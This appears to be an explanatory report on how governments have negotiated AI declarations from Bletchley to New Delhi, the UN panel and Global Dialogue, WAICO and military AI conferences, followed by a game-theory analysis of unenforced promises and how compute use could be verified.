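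JD Vance, the US vice president, spoke in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, as GZERO Media (2025) reported. His main argument was that AI could bring a new industrial revolution only if innovators took risks, and that overregulation would deter them, according to VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted his warning that too many rules could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

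Vance aimed much of this at European law. He complained that the EU's privacy rules put small companies at a disadvantage and that its rules for online platforms pushed American firms towards censorship. He also warned countries against accepting cheap technology from authoritarian states, which he compared to "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. His audience took him to mean China.

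The case against heavy regulation does not fully explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, because the statement did not regulate anything. The US government gave no immediate reason. CSIS reported that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit the text much better, because its title contains the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and governments used it to reaffirm their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance.

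The new administration also had little time to bargain. Diplomats usually work on a summit's final document for weeks and leave only a few disputed passages for the leaders, according to Worldcrunch's account of the refusal. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that a version ready for adoption was circulating by 7 February, 18 days after Trump's inauguration. For an administration that disliked the whole approach, refusing to sign was easier than rewriting the text.

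The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided "harder questions" about national security. This was nearly the opposite of the American objection, since the United States apparently wanted less governance altogether. The prime minister's office also told reporters that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords that July, repeated the points about governance and security and added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

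Downing Street denied following Trump. A spokesperson said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

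In 2026 Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about governance and national security than the Paris text. This weakens its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris, since the same gaps should have stopped it from endorsing the New Delhi text. Britain and the United States have made the same choice on all five summit texts, as one would expect if Britain wanted to avoid an open split with its closest ally. But there is no direct evidence of that motive, and governments may be less demanding about a text when nobody else is refusing it.

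### New Delhi: both names on a text about voluntary initiatives

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, pushed for a long list of signatories. On Friday 20 February 2026 he expected at least 70, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). He told reporters, as quoted by Common Dreams, that there was already "huge consensus" and that "we are just trying to maximize the number". India delayed publishing the declaration until Saturday so that more governments could join.

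Press totals differ because outlets counted on different days and sometimes left out the organisations. Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for 'safe, reliable and robust AI'* put the initial count at 86 countries and two international organisations. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR, combined these into 88 endorsers. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). EnterpriseAM correctly broke this down into 89 countries and two organisations.

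An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) dates from between these counts and lists Bangladesh but not the other two. It identifies the organisations as the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel, although these governments were at war or close to it.

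The passage closest to the subject of safety is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, governments called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for building trust and gaining the benefits of the technology. They noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation. The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the declaration. It is unclear whether "security aspects" means protecting an AI system from hackers, protecting a country from an AI system, or both.

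The rest of the declaration mostly lists initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared collection of testing tools, a network of scientific institutions, and a guide to training workers. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. In six places the governments only "take note" of the initiatives, and they never use "resolve", which they had used at Bletchley. A country could therefore endorse the declaration without joining any of the initiatives.

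Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation. On the Friday, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI policy "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He said that policies built around safety and "speculative risks" protect established companies from competition and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". The last remark supports CSIS's account of why the United States had refused to sign the Paris text.

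Kratsios also advised governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. After hearing this, a reporter for Common Dreams concluded that the United States would not endorse the declaration, but a day later India published a list of endorsers that included the United States.

The endorsement is less of a reversal than it looks. The declaration does not contain the word "governance", and the endorsing governments agreed to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. Kratsios's speech is consistent with this view, since he accepted that some public-interest rules are necessary for people to trust AI, provided that each country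 makes its own. His warning about symbolic efforts is harder to reconcile with the endorsement, because the declaration only takes note of voluntary projects and is therefore almost entirely symbolic.

The administration also wanted to sell American AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the visit as an offer of the technology to allies. Kratsios announced new finance for developing countries that import American systems and a scheme to bring their leading companies into the export programme. He reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed export rules that put India in a "supposed second tier". On the same Friday the two countries signed a bilateral declaration in favour of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy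 and robust AI'* (2026) reported. Refusing India's main text the next day would have undercut that message, and endorsing it had no drawback for the United States.

The mild wording was already in place ten days before Kratsios spoke. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from 10 February, matches the final version almost word for word. American pressure at the summit itself therefore did not produce the wording, though the Americans may have influenced earlier drafts. On the day Kratsios rejected global governance, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement of the same text as a sign of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance".

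China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, though Perrigo described it as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year and took place in the capital of a strategic rival. Its endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what it wanted from the summit. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier development was so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent in China, that other countries could not force a global conversation. On this view, India could get almost 90 countries to endorse the declaration without gaining any influence over the two that mattered most.

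Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She saw the American endorsement as a bad sign, arguing that a government that had refused to sign in Paris would only have accepted an agenda that the AI industry approved of, not one that protected the public.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more generous. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought it mattered most "that there are any commitments at all". He wanted countries to develop them into binding law. Kak is right about the content, since it is hard to find a sentence in the declaration that would oblige a company or a government to protect anyone. Russell's defence depends on later texts building on earlier ones, but neither the Paris nor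 the New Delhi text took up Seoul's thresholds for severe risk.

### Did agreement widen as the texts asked for less?

The number of endorsing countries roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but governments wrote less and less about the most serious dangers.

| Text | Severe risks it names | Most specific undertaking on safety or security |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic harm, including from misuse and loss of control | Support an international research network |
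| Seoul Declaration | None individually | Promote cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Work on proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the next summit |
| Paris statement | None | Keep addressing risks to information integrity |
| New Delhi declaration | None | Deepen understanding of "potential security aspects" |

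The number of signatories at each summit mostly reflects how many governments were invited. Only 11 parties endorsed the Seoul Declaration because the hosts brought only that group together, and Britain had deliberately kept the Bletchley summit small. France and India opened their summits to most of the world, so their longer lists of signatories don't show that weaker texts persuaded any government to sign.

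Tracking the same countries across summits gives a fairer test. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul ministers' statement, 21 endorsed the Paris text and 25 endorsed the New Delhi one. The Paris text was less demanding on severe risk than the Seoul statement, yet six of the 27 did not endorse it: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States. Some of these may have had no strong objection, or may not have sent anyone with authority to agree. Even so, the drop in Paris counts against the idea that weaker promises are enough to widen agreement.

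China's record fits that idea better than America's. China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement, the most specific text, but it did endorse the two later texts that name no severe risks. It has not endorsed any summit text that names such risks since Bletchley. The United States endorsed the Seoul statement, then refused a much vaguer text nine months later.

The change of government in Washington helps explain that refusal, but it explains only part of the pattern. The Biden administration had helped build the network of safety institutes, and Vance opened his Paris speech by turning away from the subject of safety. A year later, however, the same Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi text, which dropped the references to diversity, gender equality and the UN dialogue and included approving language about industry-led measures and national sovereignty. The Trump administration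 seems to have cared more about whose political vocabulary a declaration used than about how much it demanded.

The choice of host also mattered, mainly because the host leads the drafting and sends the invitations. India wanted a text about access and development that almost anyone could accept, and it kept the list of signatories open to collect more names. The United States also had commercial reasons to please India. But friendship with the host is a poor explanation on its own, since the United States refused a text from France, a treaty ally, and China endorsed one from India, a rival whose summit it barely attended.

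Exclusion from the core group may matter to China as much as the content. China took no part in the Seoul leaders' session, and the ministers' statement drew on a testing programme from which the allies had already excluded it. France and India set that programme aside and wrote for a much wider group, and China endorsed both of their texts. Those texts also dropped the language on severe risks, so it is unclear from the record which change brought China back. A text that named those risks, and that China had helped write from the start, would separate the two explanations, but no host has attempted one since Bletchley.

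## Agreed texts at the United Nations and the conferences on military AI

All 193 members of the United Nations have a seat and a vote in its General Assembly, whereas summit hosts choose their guests. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations and are not legally binding. The United States and China each led one in 2024, and the Assembly adopted both by consensus. Since then the two countries have disagreed about whether the UN should have a leading role in AI. The 2024 resolutions left out military AI, which has its own series of conferences. Neither country endorsed the latest conference text in February 2026.

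### One resolution each

The General Assembly adopted the American resolution first, on 21 March 2024. Member states used it to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would also help sustainable development, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China was among the 123 other countries that co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The Chinese resolution followed on 1 July with more than 140 sponsors. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports American support for it, but not whether the United States was one of the sponsors. A government can join a consensus without putting its name to the draft as a co-sponsor, simply by not asking for a vote.

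The American text is mainly about how countries should govern AI. It calls on them to protect personal data, safeguard human rights and monitor AI for risks. The Chinese text is about capacity building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. It urges international cooperation, including the transfer of technology to developing countries, and a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".

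Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role". He also criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying it did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had supported that phrase, which the Assembly adopted the same day. As at Bletchley, the two governments agreed on a text without settling their dispute over technology controls.

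Both resolutions cover only civilian AI. Fu said that military AI was also very important and that China broadly supported the idea of a separate resolution on it. Leaving out military uses probably made consensus easier, since no government had to accept even a political limit on its armed forces.

### The scientific panel

In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It acted by consensus again, seven months after Donald Trump returned to office.

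The panel assesses evidence on AI for governments. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described the panel as a counterpart to the UN's climate panel, according to Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley.

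There was no longer consensus when the Assembly considered the panel's members in February 2026. It approved them by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly had already established the panel the previous August, although Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, describes the February vote as establishing it. According to the commentary, American representatives said that the UN should not dictate AI governance and that Washington would work with "like-minded nations".

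The United States voted against the panel but could not block it, because the Assembly can decide by majority. A week before the first Dialogue, the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The United States has no obligation to act on the panel's work.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is for discussion and cannot make rules. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to help close digital divides. It covers civilian but not military AI. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Guterres told the opening session that AI "does not respect that line", because armies were using the same models and chips.

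The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. Other counts put the number of countries at about 170. Either figure is nearly twice the number of countries that supported the New Delhi declaration.

The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

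- AI holds promise for development, but countries must weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit from AI, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
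- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These are the co-chairs' observations, which governments did not have to endorse, so the attendance of 163 countries does not show that they agreed. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* shows that civil society groups had asked for the summary to include bans on AI that applies lethal force and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None of the four areas includes a prohibition.

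The emphasis on access reflects what governments wanted. During the preparations, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. According to EIN Presswire, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The earlier summits in Paris and New Delhi had also shifted towards access.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found little common ground on other subjects. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. Neither Japan's statement nor the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, mentioned human rights. The scholars also found that governments had said very little about where countries could work to stop AI from threatening peace or security. They thought universal access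 to AI was the theme most likely to lead to commitments. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027.

### Washington's objection

American opposition predates the Geneva meeting. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the United States was the only country to object, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

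He repeated the objection at the UN Security Council in September 2026, by which time the administration was calling all AI "superintelligence". Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He argued that each country's elected representatives should make its rules. He also said the United States had already acted to keep frontier development safe, so there was no reason to pause or constrain it with new global structures. At the New Delhi summit, he had argued that central control in the name of safety increases the danger of AI becoming a tool of tyranny.

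These objections would be serious against an international agency that could license or halt AI models, but they are weaker against the panel and the Dialogue, which can only report and discuss. Kratsios's word "drift" suggests he objects to what such bodies might become. But his case for national rules does not address harm that crosses borders, such as the misuse of open-weight models. At the same Security Council meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to cooperate on AI's risks and said that no single actor should dominate the technology.

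The US administration does accept international texts when it chooses the partners and the subject. In June 2026 it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on the supply chain for chips and AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, promoted partnerships among free-market economies and said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

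### China's own organisation

China's official position is almost the opposite. At the Geneva Dialogue, its representative, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026). He also said that countries had a right to choose their own AI products without being forced to take sides. That principle appeals to many developing countries and helps Chinese companies compete with American ones.

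Ten days later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed in July 2025. The organisation is outside the UN system and will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres, who spoke in Shanghai the next day, called it a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had launched in 2023.

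*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, and governments have handled it as one. China ratified it first, in early November, and said there were 38 founding members (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia published its acceptance on 18 November (Sputnik, *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定*, 2026).

It is less clear whether the treaty is in force. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the starting date, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may confuse the two. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported after the signing that the organisation had not yet settled its leadership and governance.

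WAICO therefore has a firmer legal form than any of the summit declarations. Its stated aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but its members have described its practical work as sharing technology, coordinating national strategies, and running joint research and training. A treaty for these purposes can bind its members without limiting the models that China's developers build.

WAICO's membership does not bring China and the United States closer to a common text either. The United States is not a member, and most of the members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official criticised "unilateral coercive measures" and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in war against Iran. If such criticism is typical of its meetings,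 the United States will have even less reason to join.

### Three conferences on military AI

The Netherlands started a separate series of conferences on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, nine months before the Bletchley summit. Their texts are also political declarations, but the United States and China have both stopped endorsing them.

| Conference | Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
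|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Statement of principles | 35 | No | No |

The Hague text was a general appeal for responsible use and was easy to endorse. At the same conference, the United States proposed its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have since endorsed it, but China has not. In Seoul, governments tried to turn the general appeal into more practical guidance. China attended but did not endorse the result. It had done the same at the civilian AI summit in Seoul four months earlier.

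Endorsement fell most sharply at A Coruña, in Spain, where fewer than half of the 85 participating countries endorsed the text. The text affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Governments would share information about their oversight arrangements only where national security allowed. Two weeks later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

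The subject probably explains much of that contrast. In New Delhi governments mostly took note of voluntary projects, whereas at A Coruña they set mild expectations for their own armed forces. Each power could fear that its rival would ignore those expectations. The change of administration in Washington also matters, since the United States had endorsed both earlier texts under Joe Biden. The two powers have discussed military AI directly with each other, so their absence from the list does not mean that they see no danger. Kenya will host the next conference in April 2027.

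### Drafting rules on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members include the United States, China and Russia. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

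The convention's members have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Members decide by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia can block a text alone. Still, the mandate goes further than anything from REAIM, because it requires experts to produce a draft and keeps both the United States and China in the negotiation.

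### Universal forums or small groups?

One argument for a universal forum is fairness. Countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. EJIL: Talk! contrasts the Dialogue with forums such as the G7, where most countries have no seat. A second argument is that open-weight models spread to every country, so rules will work better if governments everywhere accept them, and governments are more likely to accept rules they helped to write.

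However, the UN's large membership makes agreement difficult. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. She said groups of willing countries should act first, as they have on climate change. Officials within the UN system have also turned to smaller groups. Just after the Dialogue, the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission to expand access to AI. It has about 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and China's ZTE. Critics objected that it had no members from civil society or universities.

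Small groups can move faster and discuss more technical matters. The allies who met separately at Bletchley agreed on the outline of a testing programme, which the 163 delegations at the Geneva Dialogue did not attempt. But the allies left out China, so their programme cannot cover the second-largest source of frontier models. Pax Silica and WAICO have the same weakness, since each includes only one of the two powers.

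For severe risks from frontier models, the case is therefore strongest for a very small group that includes both the United States and China. A universal forum is better suited to spreading access and scientific evidence, which benefit from having many countries take part. Even the Global Times commentary, which urges Washington to work through the UN, lists tasks the two governments could take up together, including warning each other of major AI incidents and comparing methods for testing frontier models.

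## When a promise without enforcement can change what a rival does

Even a small group that included both the United States and China would have no court or police force to make either country keep its word. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when a promise between such rivals can work anyway. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such statements can be useful but do not reliably lead to good outcomes. Much depends on what each side would gain by breaking its word.

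### Two simple games

Suppose states A and B must each choose between restraint (holding back the most dangerous AI development) and racing (developing AI as fast as possible) without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how much each state values each outcome, with A's score first.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A races, B restrains | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
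| A restrains, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back makes no difference here, because even if A is certain that B will keep it, A does better by racing.

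In the assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, a state that races alone gets less than it would if both restrained. Each state now wants to restrain if the other does and to race if the other does. A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain. If that probability is *p*, A can expect:

- 4*p* from restraint, because it gets 4 if B restrains and 0 if B races;
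- 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing.

Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must be at least two-thirds.

A statement can therefore change what a state does without changing its payoffs. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will restrain, it expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If a joint declaration raises A's estimate to 70%, it expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it restrains. The declaration would not change A's choice if it raised the estimate only from 20% to 50%, or if A had already been confident enough to restrain.

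### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the mathematician Robert Aumann questioned whether a promise should raise the estimate at all. In the assurance game, a state that intends to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. Aumann concluded that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

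Suppose A initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B is sincere, and sincere states always promise restraint. If states that intend to race always promise it too, hearing the promise leaves A's estimate at 50%. If only a fraction *q* of them do, the estimate rises to 1/(1 + *q*). It reaches the two-thirds needed to persuade A only if *q* is one-half or less, which means at least half of the states that intend to race must be unwilling to make the promise.

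Farrell and Rabin distinguish two tests of a credible promise. A promise is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to keep it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. A promise of restraint fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game it passes the first but fails the second. Aumann's point was that a state would want its rival to believe the promise even if it planned to break it. Farrell and Rabin accepted his logic but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. In the assurance game, a state that expects to be believed does best by keeping its promise.

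Charness tested the question on 252 people in Barcelona, almost all of them students. In one game, which had the same two-thirds threshold as the assurance game above, players cooperated 40% of the time without messages and 90% of the time when one player in each pair could first send a written note saying what they intended to do. Cooperation with messages was about as high when the threshold was five-sixths or seven-eighths. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative.

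The effect was much weaker when senders chose their move before writing the note. Cooperation was 47%, compared with 35% in the same game without messages, and the difference was not significant under the strictest statistical test. Governments at Bletchley Park were closer to this second case, because they had mostly settled their AI policies before they agreed on a text.

An earlier experiment gave Aumann more support. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found that agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate whatever they planned to do themselves. Charness reports that cooperation in their game was 19% without messages and 42% when both players sent one. When he repeated the game with only one sender per pair, cooperation was 90%. The difference may be due to the number of senders, the use of computer messages or the different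 group of students.

These experiments, in which students played for about $10, are a poor guide to how governments behave. They do show that people often believe and keep promises that, by Aumann's logic, they have no reason to believe. They also show that this quickly stops when cheating pays more than cooperating.

### Reputation and costly signals

States deal with each other on many subjects, so a state that breaks a promise about AI could lose trust in trade or security talks. Suppose this loss is worth 1.5 points to a state that races while its rival keeps its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is then worth 2.5 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. This turns the game into an assurance game, as would any loss greater than 1 point.

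Concern for its reputation can lead a state to keep an unenforced promise only if other governments can tell when it has broken the promise. The Bletchley Declaration is too vague for that, so a government that ignored it would lose little reputation.

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because someone without that intent would not make the sacrifice it requires. The economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi developed the idea separately. One example, from the "Cheap Talk" chapter of Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, is a classics degree from Harvard, which may teach nothing that an employer needs but is still good evidence of intelligence and enterprise because it is so hard to get.

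In the assurance game, a sincere state gains 2 points if its signal moves both sides from racing to restraint, while a state determined to race gains only 1 point from being believed. If sending the signal means giving up 1.5 points, only the sincere state benefits from sending it, so its rival can tell from the signal whether the state is sincere.

But a large sacrifice is not always enough to show that a state is sincere. An insincere state might value the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, where it gains 3 points by persuading its rival to hold back while it races. Any sacrifice large enough to deter that state would also deter a sincere one that gains only 2. The most useful signals are therefore acts by which a cheat loses more than an honest state. For example, an honest state that admits inspectors to its data centres gives up some secrecy, while a cheat that does so probably loses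 everything it hoped to gain.

Endorsing a declaration is a poor signal by either standard, because it costs an honest state and a cheat equally little.

### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish cheating. Suppose the states play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, and each holds back until it sees the other race, and then races forever. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy.

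Let a point in the next period be worth *d* points today, where *d* is between 0 and 1. A patient government has a *d* close to 1. The figure is lower if leaders expect to leave office soon, or if they think that one side could win the AI race permanently and make later punishment impossible. Now suppose that cheating goes unseen for *L* periods. The value of each course of action is:

- permanent restraint: 3/(1 − *d*);
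- cheating: [4(1 − *d*<sup>*L*</sup>) + *d*<sup>*L*</sup>]/(1 − *d*), because the cheat gets 4 in each period until its rival finds out and 1 in each period after that.

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*d*<sup>*L*</sup>, or *d*<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 1/3. If the rival notices after one period, *d* has to be at least 0.33, which even a fairly impatient government could meet. If it takes four periods, *d* has to be at least 0.76, and if it takes twelve, at least 0.91. Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping its promise, shortens *L*, so a cheat has less time to profit before its rival responds. It can therefore sustain an agreement without any power to punish.

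Repetition also makes a precise declaration useful, because both sides need to know in advance which acts count as cheating. But Aumann's objection still applies. As Farrell and Rabin point out, a state that plans to cheat would also like its rival to adopt a trigger strategy, because it gains while the rival is still restraining itself.

The simple calculation is probably too optimistic about AI, because it assumes that a cheater loses its advantage as soon as its rival responds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can each change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. A firm that races in secret keeps its lead even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

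Their results depend on the level of danger. When it is low, firms race no matter how quickly they can observe each other. When it is high, a slow and safe pace can last no matter how long cheating takes to detect. In between, both racing and a safe pace are stable outcomes, but the safe pace lasts only if firms discover cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to reveal progress on unreleased models. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Half a year of hidden racing could gain a country about as much ground as separates Chinese models from American ones.

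Faster detection can also make a firm less willing to stop first. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. A firm that expects to find out quickly when its rival has stopped may wait for proof. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened. Once monitoring is fast enough, an early stop becomes possible again.

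### What could inspectors check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country is using its declared computing power as it says, and that it has no large undeclared supply. The working paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which is the scale of frontier training.

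New chips are the easiest thing to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unexplained. Knowing who owns a chip does not always tell us where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

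Satellites can help find data centres, but only big ones. The table gives sizes in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size of site | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
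| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

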